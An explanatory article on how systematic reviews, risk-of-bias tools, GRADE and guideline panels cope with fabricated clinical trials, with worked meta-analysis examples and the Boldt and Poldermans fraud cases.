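# How systematic reviews and clinical guidelines cope with fabricated trials

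## How trial results become treatment guidelines

Clinical guidelines are recommendations on how to treat patients with a given condition. Government agencies, medical societies and the World Health Organization (WHO) issue them, and doctors consult them in everyday practice. They are usually based on systematic reviews, studies that find, appraise and summarise all the trials on one question by a stated method. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several trials into one estimate of the treatment's effect.

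Some published trials contain invented patients, altered results, or errors so serious that the findings are meaningless. If reviewers do not notice, the false numbers enter the review's pooled estimate of the treatment's effect, and a guideline panel may recommend a treatment that does nothing or does harm. Since the fraud cases of the late 2000s, reviewers and guideline bodies have been adding defences against such trials to a procedure that largely assumed trial reports were honest.

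Journals publish trial reports after peer review. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes systematic reviews and a handbook of methods for writing them. Since 2000, the GRADE Working Group has developed a common system for rating evidence and grading recommendations. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the group as a collaboration of methodologists, clinicians and guideline developers. Guideline bodies such as WHO and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence convene the panels that write the recommendations. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on correcting the published record, and Retraction Watch, a news site, reports on withdrawn papers and maintains a database of them.

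### The trial and its numbers

In a randomised trial of a drug, participants are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a comparator, such as a placebo. With enough participants, the two groups start out similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the drug.

The Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people) and WHO policy require investigators to obtain approval from a research ethics committee and enter the trial in a public register before they recruit anyone, according to *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Registering a trial before the first patient enrols, known as prospective registration, leaves a dated record of the plan, which readers can later compare with the published report.

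Suppose the report describes 500 participants in each group, with 50 deaths on the drug and 100 on placebo. The risk of death is 10% on the drug and 20% on placebo. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, here 0.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio alone does not show how much a patient stands to gain. For example, a risk ratio of 0.75 could mean a fall in risk from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3% (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*).

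A second trial of the same drug would not produce exactly 0.5, because chance affects who dies in each group. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if investigators repeated the trial. For ratios, statisticians calculate it on the logarithmic scale, where a halving and a doubling lie equally far from no effect. With *a* deaths among *n₁* participants on the drug and *c* deaths among *n₂* on placebo, the squared standard error of the log risk ratio is approximately

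$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n_2}$$

For this trial the sum is 0.026, so the standard error is about 0.16. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Converted back to ratios, this trial's interval runs from 0.36 to 0.69. If investigators repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

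### From the report to a pooled effect

Cochrane's *Performing the review*, a list of standards for reviewers, covers searching for studies, selecting them, collecting their data, assessing risk of bias, synthesising the results and assessing the quality of the evidence, in that order. The reviewers search databases and trial registers, then screen what they find against eligibility criteria they set in advance, such as the type of patient and the comparator. They judge eligibility from the report's description of the trial, so a well-written report of a fabricated trial passes as easily as a report of a real one.

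Next, reviewers extract the data. Higgins and colleagues note that for an outcome with two possibilities, such as death or survival, a meta-analysis needs only the numbers of participants with and without the outcome in each group, which is four numbers for a trial with two groups. Reviewers rarely see the individual participant data, the trial's raw records with one row per patient.

The reviewers then assess risk of bias, the chance that a trial's design or conduct skewed its result. They ask, for example, whether staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get. The assessment assumes that the trial took place as reported. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues point out in *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (2024) that many untrustworthy reports describe sound methods and therefore pass.

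Meta-analysis comes after that. The pooled effect is a weighted average of the trials' results, and in the common inverse-variance method each trial's weight is one over its squared standard error. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, write the formula as

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum Y_i \,(1/SE_i^2)}{\sum (1/SE_i^2)}$$

where *Yᵢ* is the effect in trial *i* (for risk ratios, its logarithm) and *SEᵢ* is its standard error. These weights make the pooled effect as precise as possible. Suppose the reviewers have found two more trials of the made-up drug, both with no difference in deaths, and call the first trial A.

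| Trial | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio | Standard error (log scale) | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.50 | 0.161 | 38.5 | 46% |
| B | 45 of 300 | 45 of 300 | 1.00 | 0.194 | 26.5 | 32% |
| C | 30 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 1.00 | 0.231 | 18.8 | 22% |

The pooled risk ratio is 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.90, so the drug appears to save lives. If trial A never took place and is removed, the pooled risk ratio becomes 1.00, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.34, and there is no sign of benefit. Reviewers call this recalculation a sensitivity analysis. It is easy to do once somebody suspects trial A, but the pooling formula does not check whether a trial took place.

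The weighting also favours a fabricator who claims a large trial. With the same death rates in groups of 200, trial A would have had a weight of 15.4, and the pooled interval would have included 1. Claiming 500 per group multiplies the weight by two and a half, an increase for which an honest team would have to recruit 600 more patients.

The calculation so far is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the trials estimate a single true effect. A random-effects model assumes that the true effects differ from trial to trial, and adds an estimate of their spread to every squared standard error before taking the inverse. This brings the weights closer together, so small trials count for relatively more, and it widens the confidence interval when the results disagree. In the example, the simplest version of the model gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.78 with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28.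 The interval now reflects the disagreement between trial A and the others, but the invented trial still pulls the estimate well away from 1.

### From the pooled effect to a recommendation

The reviewers finish by using the GRADE system to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, illustrate this with a review of compression stockings on long flights. For symptomless deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), nine trials with 2,637 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.10 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26), and the certainty was high. For travellers at low risk, this means about 1 clot per 1,000 people instead of 10. For clots in superficial veins, the risk ratio was 0.45, but the confidence interval of 0.18 to 1.13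 did not rule out a small increase, and the certainty was only moderate.

Guideline panels, not reviewers, normally make the recommendations. In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann and colleagues firmly separate this job from rating the evidence. The panel weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms, considers what patients value and what the treatment costs, and then recommends for or against it, strongly or weakly. A panel may make a weak recommendation even when the certainty of the evidence is high. The handbook's example is adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for an inoperable form of lung cancer. Good trials show that this extends life by a few months, but the burden of treatment is heavy enough that a panel may recommend it only weakly.

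For the made-up drug, the panel would receive a table row with a risk ratio, a confidence interval and a certainty rating. Its members might never open the report of trial A.

### Kinds of false report

When data are invented, some or all of the patients never existed. Altered data come from real patients, but someone has changed the values, for instance by moving deaths from one group to the other. A duplicated trial is one trial published as two or more. Reviewers who miss the duplication count the same patients more than once and give the trial too much weight.

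Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on author lists. A person who buys a place cannot vouch for the data, even if someone really collected them.

Honest errors can also invalidate a trial's result. If the codes for treatment and placebo are accidentally swapped, for example, a drug that doubles deaths appears to halve them. Wilkinson and colleagues mention this error, along with a failure in the computer service that allocates patients and severe mistakes in the analysis code.

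*Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* quotes the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of misconduct, which is limited to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and explicitly excludes unintended error. Cochrane instead uses the term "problematic study" for any study, published or not, that raises "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted it. A fabricated trial, whose data were wholly or partly invented, is one kind of problematic study.

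The definition leaves intent aside. Bero, Cochrane's senior research integrity editor, stresses in the presentation *Trustworthiness of studies included in systematic reviews* that the focus is on studies, not on researchers. This focus is practical because reviewers who find impossible numbers in a report usually cannot tell whether someone invented them or made a spreadsheet error, and the damage to the pooled effect is the same either way. An accusation of fraud can also have severe consequences for someone who merely made a mistake. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) therefore warn users of *INSPECT-SR*, a tool for judging whether trials can be believed, not to treat it as a test for fraud.

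Intent does matter for judging the same authors' other trials. Someone who fabricated one dataset may well have fabricated more, whereas a coding error gives little reason to doubt the next study.

### Retractions and expressions of concern

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. Under COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), editors should consider one when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or honest error. Other grounds include plagiarism, unethical research and an undisclosed major competing interest, so a retraction does not always mean the data were false. In 2025 COPE revised the guidelines to name paper mills, fictitious authorship and undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

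An expression of concern is a weaker notice that warns readers a paper is in doubt. COPE advises editors to issue one when concerns are substantial and credible but the editors lack the information to decide on a correction or retraction, or when resolving a credible concern will take some time, such as several months. Editors may later clear, correct or retract the paper, but sometimes they cannot settle the matter and the notice stays.

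Reviewers cannot assume that a trial is reliable just because it has no retraction notice. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that a journal may take years to retract a problematic trial, if it ever does.

### Who can stop a false report

An ethics committee can refuse a trial before it begins, and the investigators are responsible for registering it. Neither step guarantees that the patients will exist, since a fabricator can register a trial and never run it. Once the investigators submit a report, the journal's editors are responsible for checking it, with advice from peer reviewers, but both groups may have little more than the manuscript to examine.

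Cochrane expects systematic reviewers to search for retractions in sources such as the Retraction Watch database, and to exclude any retracted trial. Its policy also tells them to leave out problematic studies that no journal has retracted, unless they can resolve the problems. This requires a trustworthiness assessment, which checks whether the reported methods and results can be believed and is separate from the assessment of bias. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers do it independently before anyone extracts data, so that nobody spends time appraising the methods of a trial that may not have happened. Bero holds reviewers responsible because they control what goes into their review, and she asks them to pass their findings on to others who can act on the original paper.

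If doubts about a trial surface after a review that includes it has been published, the journal that published the trial has to investigate and, where warranted, retract it. A retraction does not automatically change the review. In June 2026 Cochrane announced that it was matching retraction records against the trials in its published reviews and would add a warning note to each affected review. Under Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies*, the review's authors then repeat the analysis without the retracted trials and reassess the certainty of the evidence. An editor decides whether a further note is enough or Cochrane should withdraw the review.

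The guideline panel has the last chance to exclude untrustworthy trials before a recommendation reaches doctors. It can accept the reviewers' selection of trials or examine the trials itself. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that the panel that updated the international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, applied its own trustworthiness criteria and excluded 45% of the eligible randomised trials.

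## What risk-of-bias tools and GRADE do with a false trial

Before reviewers began to check whether they could believe a trial, they had two safeguards against poor evidence: the risk-of-bias assessment and the GRADE rating. Cochrane reviews still use both. How well these safeguards work against a false trial depends largely on what the fabricator wrote.

### Five domains, answered from the report

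Cochrane introduced its risk-of-bias tool in 2008 and published a thorough revision, RoB 2, in 2019. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. Reviewers apply the tool to one result at a time, for example deaths within 30 days. In each of five domains they answer a few factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm converts each domain's answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewers can override if they give a reason. The worst domain normally determines the overall judgement.

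The middle column below condenses the questions in Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*. The right-hand column contains made-up sentences that would satisfy them.

| Domain | What reviewers look for | What a false report could state |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A random sequence, hidden from the staff who enrol patients, and no suspicious pattern in the groups at the start | "A central telephone service assigned patients from a computer-generated list." |
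| Deviations from the intended treatment | Patients and carers who do not know the assignment, and an analysis that keeps patients in their assigned groups | "Placebo capsules looked identical, and we analysed all patients as randomised." |
| Missing outcome data | Outcomes for all or nearly all patients | "We followed 98% of patients to day 30." |
| Measurement of the outcome | A suitable method, the same in both groups | "Assessors unaware of the treatment took deaths from hospital records." |
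| Selection of the reported result | Agreement with an analysis plan that predates the unblinded results | "We followed the registered analysis plan." |

A report with these five sentences and a plausible table of patient characteristics would probably get a low-risk judgement in every domain. Fabricated trials even have an advantage in the third domain, because a fabricator can report complete follow-up, while real trials lose patients who move away or withdraw.

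According to Sterne and colleagues, reviewers can consult protocols, registry entries, regulatory files, ethics applications and correspondence with the investigators as well as the journal article. Some of these are harder to fake than a paper, and registry entries are dated. But the investigators write most of them, and reviewers usually support a judgement with a short quotation from the trial's own documents. If no analysis plan is available, reviewers can compare the outcomes in a paper's methods section with those in its results (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*), but a fabricator writes both sections and can easily make them agree.

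One question in the randomisation domain does concern the data themselves. Reviewers check whether the groups differed at the start by more than chance would produce, and whether they were too similar. The longer version of the guidance (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) names data fabrication as one possible explanation for excessive similarity. It cites an analysis of 5,087 trials in which John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, found more near-identical groups than chance would produce, particularly among trials that journals later retracted.

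Even so, if the report describes proper randomisation and concealment, the default RoB 2 judgement for a suspicious baseline table is only "some concerns". Reviewers may raise it to high risk after investigating. Under the guidance, they still answer the questions about the randomisation method from the report's description, without letting the odd table affect their answers. RoB 2 contains no instruction to remove the trial, whatever they decide.

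Labelling a trial as at risk of bias is a reasonable response to the problems that the tool's designers studied, because a trial with those problems still contains information about the drug. The guidance cites a meta-analysis in which trials with an inadequate or unclear random sequence exaggerated treatment effects by about 7% on average, and those with inadequate or unclear allocation concealment by about 10%. A trial without patients contains no information about the drug.

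The earlier tool covered fraud in its seventh category, "other bias". Cochrane's handbook told reviewers to judge a trial at high risk if, for example, it "has been claimed to have been fraudulent". Reviewers seem to have made little use of this. Babic, Pijuk and colleagues (2019), in *The judgement of biases included in the category "other bias"*, examined 768 Cochrane reviews from 2015 and 2016, of which 602 used the category. They sorted 4,991 explanations into 29 groups. The most common were baseline characteristics, funding and sample size. None of the named groups was fraud, although a few cases could be among those filed under "other". Reviewers also judged the same problem differently. Of 162 trials marked for industry funding, reviewers put 83 at high risk, 77 at unclear risk and 2 at low risk.

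RoB 2 has no "other bias" category, and reviewers may not add domains. These changes made the tool more consistent but removed the only place where its predecessor named fraud. Two years later, Cochrane's *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) acknowledged that risk-of-bias tools "assume that the data are real" and called for a validated way to identify problematic studies.

### GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty

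Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Raters can then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias. In 2025 the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a seven-part series on the essentials of the method.

Raters use the risk of bias in single trials to judge the whole body of evidence. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raters first sort the trials into low and high risk. If the high-risk trials carry more than about 55% to 65% of the weight in the meta-analysis, raters pool all the trials and usually lower the certainty of the evidence. If the low-risk trials carry at least about 35% to 45%, raters compare the two groups' results. They use only the low-risk trials if the results differ substantially and keep all the trials if the results are similar. They don't lower the certainty for risk of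 bias in either case.

The paper illustrates this with corticosteroids for pneumonia. In three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 1.00 day. In six trials at high risk, with 359 patients, the average was 4.41 days. The reviewers relied on the three low-risk trials. This rule would work equally well against a fabricated trial with poorly described methods, but it favors a fabricated trial whose report describes excellent methods.

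Inconsistency refers to differences in the trials' results, not in their characteristics, as *GRADE guidance 36*, an update from the GRADE Working Group, clarifies. According to *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), raters compare the point estimates, check how far the confidence intervals overlap, and see where each result lies relative to a threshold such as no effect. This domain is the most likely to expose a false trial because a fabricator cannot control other people's results, although a fabricator can read those results and invent similar ones.

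Raters may also find an innocent explanation for an outlier. If a false trial is the only one to use a high dose, for instance, they may suspect that the dose explains its better result. They should test whether this explanation is credible. If they accept it, they summarise and rate the high-dose evidence separately, where the false trial has no other trial to conflict with.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) is about indirectness, a mismatch between the trials and the question a panel is asking. Raters might lower the certainty of the evidence if the panel wants to know about elderly patients but the trials enrolled only young adults. A fabricated trial can avoid this downgrade because its fabricator can invent patients who match the question.

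To judge imprecision under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters check whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold that matters for the decision and whether the trials enrolled enough people. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of probiotics for preventing diarrhoea in children over five who take antibiotics. Four trials with 624 participants produced a risk ratio of 0.81, but the interval ran from 0.53 to 1.21. The certainty was low because of imprecision and risk of bias. A fabricator could easily narrow that interval by inventing several hundred more children.

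Publication bias arises when investigators, journals or sponsors leave disappointing trials unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues advise raters to be suspicious when all the trials are small and industry sponsored most of them. Raters can also draw a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the pooled effect at the top, with small ones scattered evenly below. A gap where small, unfavourable trials should be suggests that some are missing. Statistical tests for this asymmetry need at least ten trials. A large false trial with no declared sponsor makes the evidence look less suspicious by Guyatt and colleagues' criteria, because the trials are no longer all small.

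GRADE's five reasons for lowering a certainty rating do not include the possibility that a trial may not have happened. *Core GRADE 4* lists 14 features that raters may consider when judging a randomised trial, from allocation to early stopping, but gives no advice on fabrication, fraud or retraction. The contents list of the older *GRADE Handbook* has no heading for these topics either. A rater who suspects that a trial was invented will not learn from these two documents whether to lower the rating, or by how many levels.

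Downgrading the certainty of the evidence is probably not an adequate response to a false trial. Moving from high to moderate certainty changes the label on the pooled effect but leaves the false number in place. Cochrane's policy of excluding problematic studies before the analysis avoids this, and GRADE then applies to the trials that remain. There is less agreement about what to do with reviews that already contain a retracted trial. According to presentation slides published by the US National Academies, there will be disputes over how much retracted data, or how large a change in the effect or the GRADE rating, should trigger action.

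### A conspicuous fabrication and a modest one

In an invented example, four genuine trials of a drug each enrol 200 patients per group, and 40 patients die in each group. Each trial has a risk ratio of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.20 on the log scale. The pooled risk ratio is 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.22.

A fabricator now publishes a fifth trial with a risk ratio of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.15, which corresponds to about 580 patients per group, with 58 deaths on the drug and 116 on placebo. Each genuine trial has a weight of 1/0.20², or 25, and the false one has a weight of 44.4. The logarithm of 0.50 is −0.693 and that of 1.0 is zero, so the fixed-effect average is −0.693 × 44.4/144.4 = −0.213. This converts back to a pooled risk ratio of 0.81, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.95, so the drug appears to save lives.

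To measure how much the trials disagree, statisticians calculate

$$Q=\sum w_i\,(Y_i-\bar Y)^2,\qquad I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of trial *i*, *Yᵢ* its log risk ratio, *Ȳ* the fixed-effect average and *k* the number of trials. If only chance separates the trials, *Q* should be about *k* − 1, here 4. The four genuine trials contribute 4.5 in total and the false trial contributes 10.2, so *Q* is 14.8. I² is the share of the variation beyond what chance would explain, in this case 73%.

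A random-effects model uses the same excess to estimate the variance of the true effects. The most common simple estimate is

$$\tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}=\frac{10.8}{113.5}=0.095$$

Adding 0.095 to every squared standard error reduces the weight of each genuine trial to 7.4 and that of the false trial to 8.5, so the false trial's share falls from 31% to 22%. The pooled risk ratio is now 0.86, and its interval, from 0.62 to 1.18, includes 1, which means no effect.

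GRADE raters would also notice the outlier, because its confidence interval, 0.37 to 0.67, does not overlap the genuine trials' interval of 0.68 to 1.48. Even without suspecting fraud, they would probably lower the certainty of the evidence for inconsistency, and perhaps again for imprecision, leaving it low.

Suppose two more cautious fabrications replace this trial. Each reports 925 patients per group, with 148 deaths on the drug and 185 on placebo, which gives a risk ratio of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.10. Each has a weight of 100, four times that of a genuine trial. *Q* is only 3.3, less than the 5 expected from chance alone among six trials. Analysts then set both I² and τ² to zero, and the two models give identical results.

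| | Genuine trials only | One false trial at 0.50 | Two false trials at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trials' share of weight (fixed effect) | none | 31% | 67% |
| Fixed-effect risk ratio | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.95) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.97) |
| Random-effects risk ratio | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | 0.86 (0.62 to 1.18) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.97) |
| I² | 0% | 73% | 0% |

The random-effects estimate is 0.86 in both cases. One trial with an extravagant result produces obvious disagreement and a wide interval, whereas with two modest trials the results appear to agree and the interval is narrow, so raters have no statistical reason to lower the certainty. A panel would then read that, for patients with a 20% risk of death, the drug prevents 28 deaths per 1,000 (from 7 to 46), possibly with high certainty. These methods handle a conspicuous outlier fairly well, but they can give a high rating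 to fabricated data that show a small benefit in a large sample with supposedly careful methods.

The rule on risk of bias can make matters worse. Suppose that staff in the four genuine trials could foresee the next assignment, so reviewers rate those trials at high risk, while the two false reports describe perfect concealment. The false trials then supply all the low-risk evidence and carry 67% of the weight. The difference between the genuine trials' risk ratio of 1.00 and the false trials' 0.80 has a P value of 0.07, but Guyatt and colleagues warn that such tests often lack power when trials are few. Raters who consider the difference important would discard the genuine trials and report a risk ratio of 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92), while other raters would keep all six trials and report 0.86, and neither group would lower the certainty for risk of bias.

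### Sensitivity analysis as a defence

The simplest sensitivity analysis leaves out one trial at a time. This exposes the problem in the first scenario, because removing the false trial returns the risk ratio to 1.00, while removing any genuine trial moves the fixed-effect result only from 0.81 to 0.77.

Leaving out one trial at a time is less revealing in the second scenario. Without either one of the false trials, the estimate is 0.89 (interval 0.78 to 1.03). The benefit is no longer statistically significant, which might prompt a careful reviewer to investigate. But losing a third of the weight would widen the interval in any meta-analysis, and the remaining false trial still keeps the estimate below 1. Reviewers would have to leave out both false trials at once to return the estimate to 1.00.

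Even then the numbers would not show which trials to believe. The genuine trials' combined interval, 0.82 to 1.22, includes 0.86, so a reasonable reader could conclude that the drug has a modest benefit that four trials were too small to detect. This happens fairly often with real drugs, and detecting such benefits is one of the main reasons for doing meta-analyses.

More often, reviewers decide which trials to leave out based on risk of bias. Sterne and colleagues recommend grouping the trials in every meta-analysis by overall risk-of-bias judgement as a default. Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages reviewers who leave high-risk trials out of the main analysis to show how adding them would change the result. Either comparison can reveal a false trial if its methods are badly described, but one with well-described methods stays in the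 restricted analysis, where it has even more influence.

Sensitivity analysis becomes much more useful when reviewers have a reason from outside the meta-analysis to doubt certain trials. They might find that both large trials came from the same author, or that neither was registered before enrolment began. They can then remove the two together and show how much of the benefit depends on them. Finding such a reason is the hard part, and neither RoB 2 nor GRADE requires reviewers to look for one.

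### What GRADE does prevent

GRADE protects considerably against false trials that are small or that disagree with the rest of the evidence. Raters lower the certainty of such evidence whatever the cause, so they don't have to prove or allege fraud. In the probiotics review, five trials with 897 participants suggested that the treatment shortened diarrhoea by 0.6 days. The trials' results varied widely (I² = 79%), and the confidence interval for the reduction was 0.02 to 1.18 days. Schünemann and colleagues show the certainty as low. If one of those trials had been invented, readers would already have had good reason not to rely on the result.

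Guyatt and colleagues use another example, a review of flavonoids (plant compounds) for haemorrhoids, to illustrate when raters should consider lowering the certainty for publication bias. The review found large reductions in bleeding and pain, but all 11 trials had industry sponsors and the largest had only 234 participants. Many fabricated trials are probably small and in thinly studied fields like these, where GRADE would limit the damage. This protection is incidental, though, and when researchers later assessed trials for trustworthiness, their concerns did not correspond to risk-of-bias or GRADE ratings.

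Panels also receive a separate effect estimate and certainty rating for each important outcome, including harms. Under the *GRADE Handbook* by Schünemann and colleagues, they consider patients' values, the cost, whether the treatment is fair and acceptable, and whether health services can provide it. If the made-up drug were toxic or very expensive, a panel might recommend it only weakly, or not at all, even though it appears to prevent 28 deaths per 1,000.

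The GRADE handbook also allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence in some circumstances. Wider considerations, such as cost and harm, protect patients least when a drug is cheap, familiar and apparently safe, because a panel then has little to weigh against the reported benefit, even if that benefit comes from fabricated data.

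## Fraud cases that reached reviews and guidelines, 2009 to 2019

Intravenous starch, beta blockers and vitamins each had a run of favourable trials from one research group, and reviewers and guideline panels used the results. Investigators later proved that some of these trials contained invented data. Other trials by the same researchers lacked ethics approval, and some were never investigated, so the same meta-analyses include both trials proven to be fraudulent and trials that are only suspected of it.

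### Joachim Boldt and hydroxyethyl starch

Patients who lose blood or go into shock need intravenous fluid. Doctors can give a crystalloid, which is essentially salt water, or a colloid, which contains large molecules meant to keep the fluid in the bloodstream. Albumin, a blood protein, is a natural colloid, and hydroxyethyl starch is a synthetic one. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published dozens of trials of these fluids.

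In December 2009 the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* published Joachim Boldt's comparison of starch and albumin for filling the heart-lung machine before heart surgery, and readers doubted that it was authentic. Wiedermann and Joannidis (2018) report in *The Boldt scandal still in need of action* that the trial had no ethics approval or written patient consent, and that patient or laboratory data were missing. The hospital in Ludwigshafen had not supplied albumin for heart surgery since 1999. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. The regional medical authority then looked for ethics approvals for Boldt's other Ludwigshafen studies and could not verify them for 88 publications. In March 2011 the editors of 18 journals announced that they would retract all 88.

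Missing approval does not prove that data are false. The hospital reported false data in at least 10 of the 91 studies it evaluated. By June 2018, journals had retracted 20 of 44 randomised trials of starch or albumin with Boldt as an author. In their flowchart, Wiedermann and Joannidis attribute 14 of these retractions to missing ethics approval and six to fabrication or falsification, but in their text they count at least nine trials with falsified data. The first inquiry covered only papers from 1999 onwards, so most of Boldt's earlier trials, from the University of Giessen, were not retracted.

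*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) pooled 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids in critically ill patients, including seven of Boldt's older trials. With Boldt's trials included, the risk ratio for death on starch was 1.07 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14). Without them, it was 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17), or about 15 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. In the trials by other researchers, starch also raised the risk of kidney failure by 27% and the use of dialysis and similar treatment by 32%.

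Boldt's seven trials contained only 590 of the 10,880 patients. On their own they gave a risk ratio of 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality*. The published intervals imply that they carried about 10% of the weight in the meta-analysis, enough to pull the lower limit of the pooled interval down to 1.00. Including them lowered the pooled risk ratio only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.07, and either estimate gave careful readers reason to worry about starch. But many readers look first at statistical significance, and for them Boldt's trials changed the conclusion. An earlier Cochrane review had found that including or excluding his studies made no difference, according to Retraction Watch's *Does scientific misconduct cause patient harm?* (2013).

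No journal had retracted the seven trials at that point, so the team needed a reason to leave them out. Ahmed Abou-Setta, a co-author, explained in the comments under that article that the team first kept the older trials to see whether they followed the same trend as the others. The team dropped them because they showed a protective effect where the other trials showed harm. Another commenter objected that removing results because they disagree automatically strengthens the remaining ones, and that only the independent evidence of misconduct justified the exclusion. This objection seems right. It would have been safer to exclude all of Boldt's trials in advance because of the retractions, without considering the direction of their results.

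Zarychanski and colleagues concluded that the safety concerns made starch unsuitable for resuscitating critically ill patients, and European regulators began to restrict it the same year. Large independent trials probably did more to change opinion than the removal of Boldt's data. *Starch Wars*, a history of the restrictions, lists several. In 2008 a German trial of 537 patients with sepsis found more kidney injury in patients given starch. In 2012 a Scandinavian trial of 798 patients found more deaths at 90 days with starch, and a trial of 7,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand found more dialysis but no difference in deaths.

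### Don Poldermans and beta blockers before surgery

Surgery strains the heart. Beta blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so they seemed a sensible way to prevent heart attacks during and after an operation. Don Poldermans, a professor at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a family of trials called DECREASE to test the idea. DECREASE I, published in 1999, enrolled 112 patients who were about to have major surgery on their blood vessels. *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery* reports that 3.4% of those on the beta blocker bisoprolol had a heart attack or died of a cardiac cause, against 34% of the others. The investigators stopped the trial early because of this difference.

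American health agencies responded quickly. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of hospital performance measures, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality called giving beta blockers before surgery a clear opportunity to improve safety, and other bodies began to judge hospitals on their use of the drugs. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology gave its strongest recommendation, class I, to starting beta blockers in patients with ischaemic heart disease who were having high-risk surgery. A 2013 blog post from the *New England Journal of Medicine* noted that Poldermans chaired the committee that drafted the guideline.

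The investigators of POISE, a much larger trial with 8,351 patients, had already reported in 2008 that the beta blocker metoprolol prevented heart attacks but increased deaths and strokes. Supporters of the treatment attributed the conflict with the DECREASE results to dose and timing. The POISE investigators had started a high dose shortly before surgery, whereas Poldermans reported starting treatment at least a week ahead and adjusting the dose gradually. If they were right, no other randomised trial could contradict the DECREASE results, because none had started treatment more than a day before surgery.

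Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. Its inquiry committee had found that he used fictitious data in one study, used patient data without written permission, and submitted two conference reports that he knew were unreliable, according to MDedge's *Shattered trust mars Don Poldermans research*. A second report followed in October 2012. Poldermans admitted misconduct but denied fraud, and blamed the gaps in his records on water damage and on the university throwing away files (Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012)).

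The strength of the evidence against him varies by trial. The investigators concluded that the data of DECREASE VI were fictitious. For DECREASE IV, one of the two trials that supported the guideline, key data were missing, and the committee that had supposedly judged the outcomes had been invented. The investigators did not examine DECREASE I, the other supporting trial, because their terms of reference went back only ten years, so it remains in doubt but has not been proven to be fabricated.

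In 2013 Darrel Francis and colleagues at Imperial College London pooled the nine trials left after they excluded the DECREASE family. There were 162 deaths among 5,264 patients on beta blockers and 129 among 5,265 on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60). The American cardiology societies commissioned their own review for a new guideline. That review, *Perioperative Beta Blockade in Noncardiac Surgery* (Wijeysundera, Duncan and colleagues, 2014), found a risk ratio for death of 0.42 (0.15 to 1.22) in DECREASE I and IV and 1.30 (1.03 to 1.64) in the other trials, close to the Imperial estimate.

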